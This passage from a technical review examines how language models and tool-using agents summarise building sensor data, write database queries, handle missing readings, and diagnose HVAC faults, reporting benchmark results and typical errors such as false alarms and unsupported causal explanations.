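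A series of five whole numbers is very different from a sensor log, and all of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Still, a building prompt can easily include the one-sentence remedy, which tells the model it may report that nothing notable happened. The remedy is only partial, because series that followed a rule except for one number remained difficult. Both o3 and o4-mini did worse on these than on random series. Building data are often of this kind, with a regular daily pattern and a few exceptions.

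*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tendency in text. In one task, nine models, including GPT-5.2, read 24 statements about a large company and 12 about a small one, and had to choose one company to invest in. Two thirds of the statements about each company were positive. Most of the models chose the larger company significantly more than half the time, while people showed no clear preference.

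Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between size and quality. That interpretation is questionable because 16 good reports out of 24 are slightly stronger evidence than 8 out of 12, so a cautious investor could reasonably prefer the company with the longer record. In their other task, which is closer to summarizing building data, models rated how strongly two events were connected when the text suggested a link without establishing one. Mai and colleagues report an increased tendency to construct causal stories.

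### How well models recognise trends, cycles and anomalies

*ChartInsighter* (2025) classified 199 erroneous statements in model-written summaries of 20 line charts. About 22% of them gave the wrong direction for a trend, such as a rise where the chart showed a fall, and 13% misstated a highest or lowest value. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a summary was wrong. The study also describes summaries that gave the overall trend but left out important turning points.

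Multiple-choice tests give a better idea of accuracy. *TS-Reasoner* (Yu, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) reports scores on TimeSeriesExam, an older test with synthetic series. GPT-4o scored 56% when given numbers and 62% when given charts, while GPT-4.1 scored 68% when given charts. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71% on the same test, but only 59% on the questions about anomalies.

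*TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent test, with 4,125 questions from 14 fields. Given the series as text, GPT-5 scored 75.7% on patterns such as trends and cycles, 62.1% on noise and 61.2% on anomalies. It used its low reasoning setting, and more reasoning raised the overall scores of two smaller OpenAI models by about four and seven percentage points. GPT-5's successors probably do better. Still, its results suggest that recognising a clear trend is easier than deciding whether an irregularity is meaningful, which is the harder part of summarising a week of building data.

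Results on monitoring data from software systems are similar. GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions in *ARFBench* correctly, compared with 24.5% for guessing. Most models were fairly good at detecting anomalies but less reliable at identifying their properties. A summary is therefore more likely to be right that something unusual happened on Wednesday than about when it began and what form it took.

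In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) had six models explain synthetic series with 100 to 500 readings. A human annotator checked each explanation against the data. The table gives the lowest and highest share of fully correct explanations among the six models.

| What the model had to explain | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A single spike on a steady slope | 46% | 98% |
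| A lasting change of level | 4% | 68% |
| Which half of the series has the steeper trend | 0% | 70% |
| An unusual drop within a repeating cycle | 0% | 24% |
| A change in how widely readings vary | 0% | 4% |

The marking was strict. In one example, the model correctly wrote that the readings had become less variable, but the annotator marked it wrong because it put the change at reading 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations. The low scores therefore include many vague or badly placed descriptions as well as false patterns. The models were also modest, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 4 31B. Even so, the gap in scores between a spike on a steady slope and a drop within a cycle is relevant to buildings, where almost every series has daily and weekly cycles.

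*MMTS-BENCH* reports similar results for stronger models. The models were less accurate on seasonality (a pattern that repeats at regular intervals) than on other basic features such as trend and noise, in both synthetic and real data. A model that misses the weekly cycle may report the normal fall from Friday to Saturday as an anomaly, or the normal rise on Monday as a new trend.

One possible explanation is that models track long-range structure poorly. The evidence is mixed. Models in *MMTS-BENCH* did better on questions about a whole series than on questions about one part of it. GPT-4o, working from text, answered 13% of numerical questions about a local stretch correctly within a 10% tolerance, compared with 43% overall. This suggests that models have more trouble finding the right place in the data than recognizing its general shape. Identifying a cycle requires both, because the model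 has to find the same hour or weekday several times and then compare the values. Software can easily compute an average for each hour of each weekday, and the model can then work from those averages.

### False alarms on flat and random series

Tests that always contain an anomaly can't measure how often a model reports one when there is none. In a separate task, Sivalingam and colleagues used 100 series with one to ten anomalies each. The models overcounted more often than they undercounted. In one example, the model found all nine real anomalies but also counted two ordinary fluctuations near the start. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate at counting, gave the right number 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues' model also overreported anomalies, flagging nearly every hour of simulated HVAC data as abnormal.

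The experiment by Chen and colleagues allows an estimate of the false-alarm rate for series with no event. They replaced every reading in a series with that series' mean, which gives a flat line, or with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They still scored each answer against the original label, so the published scores are not false-alarm rates. But 45.6% of the original series were normal, so a system that always answered "normal" would score 45.6%.

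On flat lines, three of the four systems scored 45.6% and the other scored 46.3%, as expected if they almost never raised an alarm. On random numbers, TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL stayed close to that level, but ChatTS scored 58.6% and Time-MQA 56.1%. A system could exceed 45.6% only by calling some of the random series anomalous, so ChatTS raised an alarm on at least 13% of the random series and Time-MQA on at least 10%. The true rates may be higher, because any alarm on a series that was originally normal lowers the score.

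False alarms seem to depend heavily on the system and the data. A flat line caused few false alarms, while noise misled only some systems. A simple trial for a building would be to give the model several weeks of data that engineers have already judged uneventful and count the trends and anomalies it reports.

Models can also help catch such errors when they have something to compare with. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether models could spot bad forecasts of synthetic series, such as forecasts with false spikes or trends of an unreasonable size, and found that they did somewhat less well than a human expert. In that task, the model checks a forecast against the earlier data. A prompt for a building summary could similarly include comparable earlier weeks beside the current one.

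## Models that query databases and run code

Letting a model run code nearly eliminated wrong averages in the captions that Zhou and colleagues tested. But a program can average the wrong readings and still return an exact-looking figure, and readers can't detect the mistake from the summary.

### From a question to a figure

Suppose the manager of the invented office asks, "Did we use less electricity last week?" A typical system answers in five steps. The model works out the quantity, the period and the comparison from the question. It then finds the points that record the quantity, either by name or in a graph of the building (a machine-readable map of rooms, equipment, sensors and the links between them). Next, it writes a query that fetches the readings. Code computes the figure, and the model puts it into words.

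| Step | What can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | Wrong period | "Last week" becomes the last seven days, which on a Wednesday covers parts of two weeks |
| Find the point | Wrong point | The model picks the HVAC meter instead of the main meter |
| Fetch the readings | Empty result taken for zero | A misspelt meter name matches nothing, and the summary reports no electricity use |
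| Compute the figure | Wrong unit | The code adds four 15-minute readings of 40 kW and reports 160 kWh for an hour in which the office used 40 kWh |
| Put it into words | Wrong meaning | The code subtracts the first week from the second, and the summary presents the increase as a saving |

All of these mistakes can occur without an error message. In pandas, a common Python library for handling tables, the sum of an empty column is 0, while a database normally returns a marker for "no value". Unless the program checks for empty results, whether they become zeros can therefore depend on which software computes the sum.

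Code can also run without errors on the right readings and still compute the wrong thing. Suppose the outage on the second Wednesday had left a gap in the office's log instead of a zero, and the query skipped the gap. The daily average would be right, at 420.25 kWh, but the weekly total would be 1,681 kWh, compared with 2,033 kWh the week before, so the false 17% fall would reappear. A program that compares totals needs to count the days with data first.

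### Finding the right point

Few building professionals can write SPARQL, the language for querying graph data about buildings. *Extraction and Analysis of Time Series Data from Building Automation Systems* (Mulayim, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) presents a Berkeley Lab tool that uses GPT-4o to turn a plain question into a SPARQL query. The query returns references to the relevant time series. The tool then fetches those series from the building automation system and makes the calculations and plots needed to answer the question. If the query returns the wrong series, the answer will be wrong even if the later steps work correctly.

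*BrickQA* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from Stanford and Berkeley Lab, explains why that first step is difficult. Labels such as *AHU_1_SAT* give a model little information, and the same structures repeat throughout a building's graph. A sensor is also rarely linked directly to its room, so the model often has to trace a path through several pieces of equipment. On BuildingQA, a set of test questions about building graphs, the best earlier methods had an average F1 of only 0.38, where F1 measures how well the rows a query returns match those from an expert's query.

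BrickQA lets the model explore the graph before settling on a query. The model searches for an item, looks at its links, tries a query and revises it, for up to 15 rounds. Its F1 was 0.291 to 0.355 higher than that of comparison systems that also worked in rounds. The benchmark tests retrieval from the graph, so Ko and colleagues switched off the parts of BrickQA that handle time periods and calculations. They tested those parts in a separate case study on operational questions, where the success rate was 90%.

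A graph may also contain a number that looks like the answer. In *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, Jung (2026) tested an agent that could query a building's graph and run Python. In eight cases, the agent had to give a setpoint at a particular time but had no record of the setpoint over time. It instead gave the design value stored in the graph, which was right in the four cases where the setpoint happened to equal it and wrong in the other four.

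### Fetching the right readings

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied failures at this step before building their own system in *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction*. They used a year of temperature data from three rooms, and HVAC experts wrote 80 questions with the correct queries in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model specially trained to write SQL.

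Fewer than 40% of the model's queries returned exactly the right result for questions in everyday language, such as "How hot is our room?", even though the prompt contained a list matching everyday words to the database's names. The model did much better when the question used the database's own names for the room and the measurement.

The model failed most often because it tried to do everything in one long, fragile query. Another major cause was missing readings, which it frequently included in calculations despite instructions in the prompt to leave them out.

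Before running a query, BrickQA uses fixed rules to check whether the dates match the period in the question, whether the query includes every sensor it needs, and whether readings from different sensors line up in time. The model sees any warnings and can revise the query. An empty result also prompts it to try again, which makes it less likely to report a false zero. But an empty result is sometimes correct. If no room went above 26 °C, a model that keeps revising could loosen the conditions until it finds a room to report.

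A query may also return many worthless readings. Jung found 104 occupancy series with data in eight real buildings, and every one held a single value for the whole year. A program calculating how often the rooms were empty would have returned "always" or "never".

The graphs of those buildings also did not include a time zone, so the test used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). That was fine for testing calculations, but it would be a serious mistake in a summary for an operator. In a city eight hours behind UTC, a query for 09:00 to 17:00 would return readings from 01:00 to 09:00 local time, and the summary would present readings from a mostly empty building as those of the working day.

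### JARVIS, a question system for HVAC data

After seeing these failures, Lee, Kang and colleagues designed JARVIS so that the language model no longer writes SQL. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters interprets the question, drafts the form of the answer, and works backwards from it to list the readings and calculations needed. An ordinary program turns that list into SQL and always filters out missing readings. Python does the calculations, and a second language model writes the reply. The filter would not catch the zero in the office example, because a recorded zero does not count as a missing reading.

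The data came from 156 HVAC units in a large building and were logged every minute for a year. Experts wrote 80 questions and answers for four invented users, two residents and two building managers. The 53 questions for one resident and one manager were used to train the first model, and the other 27 were the test set.

Three other language models scored the replies from 1 to 5. JARVIS averaged above 4.0 for truthfulness and for how well the answer fitted the question, and 3.7 for helpfulness. It beat TAG, a general method for answering questions from a database, on all three measures. TAG wrote faulty SQL for four of the 27 questions. In three more cases it found more relevant data than could fit into the prompt of the model that writes the reply.

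The team also removed parts of JARVIS one at a time. Without the step that drafts the answer first, the system gave a single average for both rooms when asked for the week's average temperature in "my room and the room next door". The model had interpreted the question correctly and outlined a sensible plan, but its instructions to the program did not follow that plan.

Removing the Python calculations lowered the quality of replies more than removing the SQL builder did, although the two versions fetched the right data about equally often. This supports doing the calculations in code even when retrieval works. The full system can still make mistakes when it writes the reply. When two temperatures were identical, it replied that one was "larger by 0".

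In a separate study, 22 people rated ten replies from different versions, and the models' scores stayed close to the median human rating, which is some reassurance about the scoring. But an average truthfulness score above 4 out of 5 doesn't show how many of the 27 replies contained a wrong number.

### The ZEB Laboratory

*Leveraging Generative AI and Semantic Data for Improved Operation* (2025) describes a system for the ZEB Laboratory, a zero-emission research building in Trondheim, Norway. One database holds a graph of the sensors and another holds their readings. GPT-4o uses both to detect anomalies, explain them and recommend actions.

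The graph can link a sensor to its room, which a bare column of numbers can't. But the model also determines what counts as abnormal, so it can retrieve the correct data and still mistake ordinary noise for a pattern. The paper reports accurate alerts with fewer false alarms. Its main test covered a single room, which is weak evidence for a whole building with hundreds of points.

### Energy and cost questions in four houses

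*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) reports the fullest test of a tool-using agent on household energy data. The test used real data from two houses in Texas in January 2018 and two in New York State in summer 2019, all with solar panels and an electric car charger. The agent, built on GPT-4o, had a month of readings at 15-minute intervals, a list of electricity prices and a tool for running Python. Its control of appliances was simulated.

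The researchers gave the agent the same 120 questions and requests for each house, which produced 480 answers. They scored each answer 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Type of question | Answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Energy analysis | 100 | 77% |
| Cost management | 80 | 49% |
| Device status and control | 100 | 86% |
| Scheduling and automation | 80 | 74% |
| Memory of the user's preferences | 60 | 97% |
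| General information and support | 60 | 98% |

The 49% for cost management includes half marks for partly right answers. Of the 80 answers, 21 were right, 37 partly right and 22 wrong, which gives a score of 39.5 out of 80. Only 26% of the answers were fully right.

The agent scored 90% on questions about past energy use and 30% on questions about past costs. It had the same readings and the same Python tool for both, so the pricing rules probably caused the lower score. Electricity cost more between 17:00 and 20:00, car charging was cheaper between midnight and 06:00, and the household earned credit for solar power it sent to the grid. The agent had to match each reading to the right rate and correctly count each amount as a charge or a credit.

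In one answer, the model counted solar generation as a cost instead of a credit. If a house bought $60 of electricity in a month and earned $15 from its panels, that mistake would turn a $45 bill into a $75 one, even though the addition was correct.

Another error came from choosing the wrong record. When users of the Texas houses asked about "AC", the agent used the record named "air", which covered cooling. It was January, and the scoring key expected the heater or furnace. Whether this was an error is debatable, since many people use "AC" to mean cooling. The agent could have avoided the problem by saying which record it had used or asking what the user meant. He and Jazizadeh give these as examples and don't count how many wrong answers each cause explains.

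The agent scored 90% for calling the right tools on cost questions, so choosing a tool was not the main difficulty. It could also get a long calculation right. In one case, it forecast the next month's bill at $51.73, and the actual figure was $52.86.

The energy answers had similar faults. Some forecasts labelled figures as kilowatt-hours without converting them from kilowatts. When asked for the "peak hours" of the past month, the agent listed single hours on particular dates, such as 21:00 to 22:00 on 24 January. The user presumably wanted to know which times of day were usually busiest. Both readings of the question lead to valid code, but the agent's does not give a useful answer.

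### What code fixes and what it leaves

Running code removes most arithmetic errors, because a Python interpreter adds a column of numbers correctly however long it is. The model still chooses the column, the period and the method, and interprets the result. If it chooses the wrong room's temperature readings, Python will average them without reporting an error.

Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave two open models multiple-choice questions about time series and supplied the data in the prompt, only through Python, or both ways. The questions came from TimeSeriesExam and from TSFU, a set of 2,000 questions about features such as trends and outliers.

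| Test and model | Numbers in the prompt | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| TimeSeriesExam, qwen3-next-80b | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |

Guessing would score about 40% on TimeSeriesExam and 29% on TSFU. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt qwen3-next-80b, which was weaker at coding. Part of the benefit for gpt-oss-120b came from shorter reasoning. It hit its reasoning limit in 27% of TimeSeriesExam answers when it had only the numbers in the prompt, compared with 4% when it used code alone.

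The team then had a language model look for specific faults in every answer. It found coding mistakes that affected the result in 4% of the code-only answers and invented values in practically none. It found misinterpreted results in 33%, compared with 40% of the answers written with only the numbers in the prompt. In 24% of the code-only answers, the general approach was suitable but the specific method or threshold was wrong. These labels are rough, since the judge was gpt-oss-120b itself and the researchers checked it against their own labels on only 36 examples, but a few doubtful labels could not explain the gap between 4% and 33%.

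In one published example, a model was asked whether the period of a square wave changed over the series. It wrote code that looked for switches between positive and negative values, found none in the second half and concluded that the wave had stopped. There were indeed no switches, but the wave had continued in a form that this test could not detect.

Rechtorík and colleagues got the best results when they gave the model both the numbers and the code tool. They did not test building data, but the reason may apply to it too. In the office example, a model that sees the ten daily readings as well as the computed averages has a chance of noticing the zero.

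### Results with newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores from the four houses don't show the best that current models can do. Jung compared five models that can run on a local computer, using the same 66 questions about a simulated office and the same tools. Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters, answered 4 correctly. Qwen3.8, a newer and slightly smaller model from the same family, answered 65 correctly. Gemma 4 answered 58 correctly and gave no answer to six of the other eight. Two older models scored zero because they hardly ever used the tool for submitting an answer, so part of the improvement is in using tools.

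With Qwen3.8, the agent's accuracy reached 0.96 on a longer set of questions about the simulated office. It was similarly accurate on real data from eight buildings, answering 375 of 394 questions correctly, although all of those questions concerned temperature and its control.

The agent failed 120 of 2,380 attempts in the main runs. In 44 cases it declined to answer although the data were there, mostly because it had searched for a room's label in the wrong place in the graph. It ran out of turns in 20, and in 14 it found the right value but put it in the wrong part of the answer form. Four answers were marked wrong only because they gave a room's full technical name. The other 38 answers, 1.6% of attempts, were plainly wrong. In 13 of these the agent swapped occupied and unoccupied periods, and the rest included wrong units, signs and equipment. A needless "no answer" is a nuisance for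 an operator, but a swapped period could make night-time heating look like normal daytime use.

These questions were easier than the ones people normally ask because each stated the period, the unit and what a positive or negative difference meant. With a question like "How much did I spend on AC last month?", the model has to infer nearly all of that. Jung's questions also excluded electricity prices, so the high scores do not show that newer models have solved the cost problem.

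A weekly building summary can resemble Jung's test more than the household's question, because it covers the same quantities every week. An engineer can choose the meters, define the week and set the units once, then check the query by hand and reuse it. This would leave the model fewer choices, though it would still have to interpret the figures.

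## Questions the data cannot answer and invented causes

Fixed queries can give a manager reliable figures for last week's electricity use, but the manager usually then wants to know why it changed. People often cannot determine the cause from a log, because several causes would have produced the same readings. In such cases a model can abstain, which means telling the reader that the data are insufficient to answer the question, or overclaim by giving an answer anyway. In a building summary, the usual overclaim is an unsupported cause, which is harder to catch than a wrong average because the reader has no figure to compare it with.

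### A saving that the office data do not show

Suppose a summary of the two office weeks attributes a 17% saving to the earlier ventilation stop. That figure comes from the meter outage. With the outage excluded, energy use rose by about 3%, so there was no saving to explain.

Even with the figure corrected, the data don't show whether the earlier stop saved energy. After weather normalisation, daily use exceeded the expected value by 1.65 kWh more in week 2 than in week 1, with a standard error of about 3.8 kWh. Even if the weather baseline is exactly right, the 95% range runs from a saving of about 7 kWh a day to an increase of about 11 kWh. If the ventilation fans draw 5 kW, stopping them an hour earlier saves 5 kWh a day, which is within that range, but so is no saving at all.

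The warmer weather and the new schedule began together, so collecting more weeks like week 2 would not help much to separate their effects. A separate meter on the fans would measure their saving directly. Without one, the manager could alternate the old and new stopping times from week to week, so that each is used in both warm and cool weeks. This office's electricity use varies enough from day to day that reliably detecting a 5 kWh saving would take roughly 20 working days under each schedule. Until then, the summary can report that ventilation has stopped an hour earlier since Monday and that the effect of this change on electricity use is unknown.

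### Causes that leave the same readings

Fault detection and diagnosis means finding that equipment is working wrongly and naming the cause. A single data series and an idea of what is normal can be enough to detect a fault, but diagnosing it also requires a reading that differs between the possible causes. Jung, whose question-answering agent the previous section described, lists six causes for a zone at the wrong temperature and the readings that would distinguish them.

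| Possible cause | What else the log would show |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the setpoint schedule | The scheduled setpoint and the setpoint in effect move together |
| Someone overrode the setpoint, or the controller is offset | The setpoint in effect moves and the scheduled one does not |
| A damper or valve is stuck | The command changes and the position does not |
| The zone gains more or less heat than before | Command and position move together to correct the temperature |
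| The air supply has lost capacity | The supply air is at an abnormal temperature, and neighbouring zones deviate too |
| The zone's sensor is wrong | The reading departs from neighbouring zones while setpoint, command and position stay the same |

A log that contains only the zone's temperature is compatible with all six causes. Adding a sensor helps only if its readings differ between the causes that remain. For example, an air handler's electricity meter shows that the machine is using more power. Telling whether someone ran it for longer, it had more air to move, or it is wearing out also requires the run signal and the airflow. A carbon dioxide sensor in a meeting room likewise gives the same high reading whether more people are in the room or less outdoor air is reaching it.

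Researchers also have trouble checking diagnoses afterwards. REHVA's *Artificial intelligence for HVAC diagnostics towards the era of large language models* points out that operating data from real buildings have no labels, since nobody records which fault was present when. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher creates the fault and so knows the correct diagnosis.

### How much a building's data can answer

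Jung's study measures what a building's data can support before any model is involved. It starts from a fixed set of questions about temperature, energy, air quality, equipment, occupancy and lighting. Each subject has up to six kinds of question, ranging from the current value to the explanation of a change. The study leaves out forecasts and recommendations because a log does not determine which ones are right.

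The questions come in three levels. For diagnosing temperature problems, a level 1 question is which zone was warmest at 15:00. A level 2 question is which zone was furthest above its own cooling setpoint. A level 3 question is whether a zone is too warm because of a setpoint override, a stuck damper or warm supply air. Not every kind of question has a third level. Occupancy questions, for instance, stop at level 2 because the log doesn't record why people come and go.

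Jung calls each level of each kind of question a rung, and there are 76 in total. Each rung has a list of the readings it needs. A building's ceiling is the share of the 76 rungs that its data support, which even a perfect model could not exceed. The table shows how the ceiling of a simulated large office in Tampa, Florida, rises as readings are added.

| Readings available | Rungs supported | Ceiling |
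|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 7 | 0.09 |
| Setpoints as well | 12 | 0.16 |
| Occupancy as well | 20 | 0.26 |
| Electricity meters for the building, its main uses and its equipment as well | 49 | 0.64 |

Of the 27 rungs still missing, 16 concern air quality, because the simulated data contain no carbon dioxide readings. The other 11 are the level 3 rungs for temperature, energy and equipment, so data from even the best-metered version of this office cannot answer any question about a cause.

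The agent in the study runs on Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters. It is instructed to abstain if the data cannot determine the answer, and to name the readings it would need. With all the meters available, its accuracy on answerable questions was 0.96, compared with 0.33 for a fixed guess for each type of answer. So for reporting values and comparing them with a reference, this office lost 27 of the 76 rungs to missing data and the equivalent of fewer than two to the agent's own mistakes.

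That conclusion depends on the model, since the five local models compared in the previous section ranged from 0 to 65 correct answers out of 66. Gemma 4, which came second, also took more than three times as long per question as Qwen3.8. A building's data limits what any model can answer, but how close a system gets to that limit can vary widely.

### Ceilings in real buildings

Jung also computed the ceiling for 37 real buildings with public graphs that link at least some sensors to their readings. The highest was 0.50 and the median was 0.16, which corresponds to 12 rungs, as many as the simulated office had with only temperatures and setpoints. Many of the graphs link control readings such as supply air temperature (32 of the 37). Only 12 link a meter for a particular use of electricity, one links occupancy and one links carbon dioxide. None links a series labelled as the whole building's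 electricity meter, so even a basic question, such as how much electricity the building used yesterday, cannot be answered from any of them.

These figures describe a research collection rather than buildings in general. Main meters appear absent partly because the version of the graphs in the study had relabelled 16 building meters as generic sensors. Counting those as main meters leaves the median at 0.16, while a stricter rule for interpreting vague labels lowers it to 0.09. The ceiling is also generous because a single carbon dioxide sensor in one zone counts as coverage for the whole building. Jung wrote the questions and checked them against practitioners' queries and programs, but no panel of building operators rated them.

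Some of the gap would be cheap to close. In 15 of 45 graphs (the 37 plus eight with no linked readings), the ceiling would be higher if all the listed sensors were linked to data. In the eight buildings that Jung examined in detail, a quarter of the linked series were unusable because of long gaps or stuck values. The study therefore recommends linking and repairing existing sensors before buying new ones. After that, the most valuable addition would be equipment power measurements for 26 of the 37 buildings and a main electricity meter for ten.

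A separate ceiling covers the controls that a graph exposes, such as setpoints and damper commands. Its median was 0.125, and 13 of the 37 buildings exposed no such controls. This ceiling measures only whether the controls are listed, and the agent never operated them.

### Questions about missing readings

To test abstention, Jung removed groups of readings from the simulated office and asked the agent 331 questions that needed them. The agent abstained on 318 and each time named a type of reading that was missing. It overclaimed on eight questions, or 2.4%, and ended five attempts without an answer.

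All eight overclaims were the setpoint answers described in the previous section, where the agent gave a stored design value. The study counts even the correct ones as overclaims, which is reasonable because the agent could not check whether the design value was still in force.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns the easier kind of unanswerable question. An agent that looks for a carbon dioxide series and finds none has a clear sign that it should stop. Questions about causes are riskier because the log usually contains readings that seem relevant, and it is easy to write a plausible explanation from them.

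### Two explanations for a cool zone

Jung tested such questions with pairs of simulated faults. In one pair, a zone of the Tampa office has run about 1 °C cooler since the middle of June. In one version, the zone's controller is offset by 1 °C, which is a fault. In the other, someone has lowered the zone's setpoint schedule by 1 °C, and the equipment is working as it should. The table compares the readings in each version with those of the normal building.

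| Reading | Controller offset | Schedule change |
|---|---|---|
| Zone temperature | −0.87 °C | −0.91 °C |
| Setpoint in effect | −1.00 °C | −1.00 °C |
| Temperature of a similar zone on another floor | +0.01 °C | +0.01 °C |
| Scheduled setpoint | 0.00 °C | −1.00 °C |

The first three rows are almost identical. The zone is cooler, the controller's target temperature is lower, and the rest of the building is unaffected. An engineer with only those readings can tell that the change is real and local, but not who or what lowered the target. The scheduled setpoint resolves this by showing whether the controller has departed from its schedule or the schedule itself has changed.

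The other pair concerns a zone whose reported temperature has risen since July. Either the sensor has drifted upwards by 1 °C, or new equipment is giving off 40 kW of heat. Both would raise the reading by about 0.7 °C. The damper that lets cool air into the zone opens further if there is real heat to remove, but stays where it was if only the sensor is wrong. The question given to the agent stated that the sensor is used only for monitoring and that the zone's controller has its own thermostat, so sensor drift would not move the damper.

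Each question named the two possible causes, asked which one the data supported, and included an instruction to abstain if the data were not enough to distinguish them. The agent attempted each of the four scenarios 20 times without the reading that distinguishes the two causes and 20 times with it.

| Pair | Named a cause without the separating reading (an overclaim) | Named the true cause with it |
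|---|---|---|
| Controller offset or schedule change | 39 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Sensor drift or extra heat | 9 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Both pairs | 48 of 80 | 33 of 80 |

The overall overclaim rate of 60% combines two very different results. The agent almost always chose a cause for the cool zone, usually the controller offset, but mostly abstained on the warm reading. Neither pattern changed much when the agent was given the missing reading. It correctly identified the schedule change in 9 of 20 attempts both with and without the scheduled setpoint. Across both pairs, in the 80 attempts that included the missing reading, the agent named the wrong cause 19 times, abstained 24 times and gave no answer four times. Random guessing between the two causes would have been correct about 40 times.

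The data were sufficient in all four scenarios, since a simple rule that checks whether the separating reading changed gets each one right. When the agent abstained on the warm reading, it nearly always asked for a second temperature sensor, which is sensible when the damper position is missing but unnecessary when it is available.

The wording of the question also affected the results. In an earlier run, Jung had not explained that the drifting sensor was separate from the thermostat. The agent identified the extra heat in 11 of 20 attempts when it was given the damper position and in 1 of 20 when it was not, which looks like proper use of the evidence. When the question included the explanation, the counts were 4 and 2, respectively.

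Four scenarios in one simulated building can't establish how often models misdiagnose faults in general. The questions also offered only two causes, whereas an operator would ask without naming any. In this simulation, a biased thermostat shows up in the recorded setpoint, which would not normally happen in a real building. Only Qwen3.8 took the test, so the result is little evidence about larger models. Still, the same agent answered 96% of ordinary questions correctly but did worse than a coin toss on causes. A developer could avoid relying on the model for diagnosis by having ordinary code check the reading that distinguishes the causes and pass on the result. Where no such reading exists, the code can pass on the list of causes that remain possible.

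### Correct labels with wrong explanations

A diagnosis can also name the right fault but explain it wrongly. Neubauer and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained it further, on examples of diagnosing faults in air handling units, which condition air and blow it through a building's ducts. Accuracy on a standard set of fault data rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model also scored above 98% on air handling units from other datasets, which were not used in its training.

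Those scores are excellent, but they measure only whether the model named the fault correctly. Neubauer and colleagues report near-perfect labels alongside incorrect causal reasoning, which they consider the most dangerous failure for HVAC applications. The model may have learned which patterns of readings accompany each label without learning how the fault produces them. It also had to be retrained separately for chillers and for the boxes that regulate airflow to individual rooms. This is consistent with learning the patterns of one type of machine, although an engineer would also need different knowledge for each type.

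The explanation matters to an operator because it determines what a technician checks. *DiagLoop* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a cooling-coil valve that is stuck closed. A dirty coil would also weaken the cooling, so the two faults can produce similar air temperatures. But dirt would not make the valve's position still read "closed" after a command to open. Even a diagnosis that names the stuck valve fails the paper's scoring if it keeps the dirty coil as a possibility or cites a water flow nobody measured.

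Researchers trained a small model on invented cases in which the cause was chosen first and a larger model then wrote the readings that should follow from it. A separate checker compared each case with physical rules written by experts. Across eight industrial systems, this method raised the share of answers with a fully correct chain of reasoning by 11.6 percentage points over the best conventional training method.

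In *CausalOPD* (2026), the same three researchers directly measured how often a small model gave the right label with wrong reasoning. With a standard training method, in which a large model supervises the small one's answers, this happened in 15.7% of cases. Training that found the first wrong step in each answer and corrected the answer from there reduced the rate to 4.4%. These figures are averages over industrial, medical and legal tasks, so they are only a rough guide to buildings, but they suggest that better training can make wrong explanations less common where someone has written down the rules.

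Rules for one kind of equipment may be wrong for another. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found none that covers faults in heat pumps, which behave in ways that cooling equipment does not, such as defrosting regularly. They warn that a model working from existing fault data could give plausible but physically wrong explanations for a heat pump.

Diagnostic software written by a language model can also fail to identify faults correctly. In *Leveraging LLM for P&ID-based Automated Code Generation in HVAC Fault Detection*, a language model read engineering drawings and wrote the code for a network of probabilities linking faults to symptoms. The code worked and the symptoms were reasonable, but in tests the network correctly identified only one fault, a stuck supply fan.

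### InsightBuild and Granger causality

Another approach is to select the cause statistically and use the language model only to describe it. *InsightBuild* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath, 2025) does this for unusual peaks in a building's energy use. It relies on Granger causality, a test of whether past values of one series help predict another.

The test fits two equations to the same readings. The simpler one predicts energy use from its own last three values:

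energy now = a₁ × energy one step ago + a₂ × energy two steps ago + a₃ × energy three steps ago + error

The other equation adds the last three values of a candidate cause, such as occupancy. If the extra terms reduce the errors by more than chance would explain, the software records an arrow from occupancy to energy. An F-statistic measures the size of the improvement. Guha Neogi and colleagues then remove some arrows that may be indirect. If occupancy predicts temperature and temperature predicts energy, they drop the direct arrow from occupancy to energy unless it is much stronger than the indirect route. A small language model, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, turns the three strongest remaining causes into two or three sentences with a suggested remedy.

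Despite its name, Granger causality tests whether one series helps predict another. Suppose a timer switches on the corridor lights at 07:00 and the chiller at 07:30, except on holidays. At 07:15, the chiller's own history doesn't show whether it is about to start, but the state of the lights does. The test would count the lights as a "cause" of the chiller's electricity use, although leaving them off would not stop the chiller. The timer controls both, and the log may not include it.

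The test can also reverse cause and effect. In an office that starts cooling at 06:00 so that rooms are comfortable by 08:00, cooling power is a good predictor of occupancy, although it doesn't cause people to come to work. The test can miss a real cause if the effect appears within a single time step, which in hourly data includes most of what happens when a large machine switches on.

Removing indirect arrows does not rule out a common cause that is missing from the log. One of the two datasets appears to come from the Berkeley Lab office described earlier, where staff closed the outdoor-air dampers to keep out wildfire smoke. No test on that log could have identified the smoke. The system also uses only about 24 readings before each peak, which is very few for estimating the six coefficients of the longer equation.

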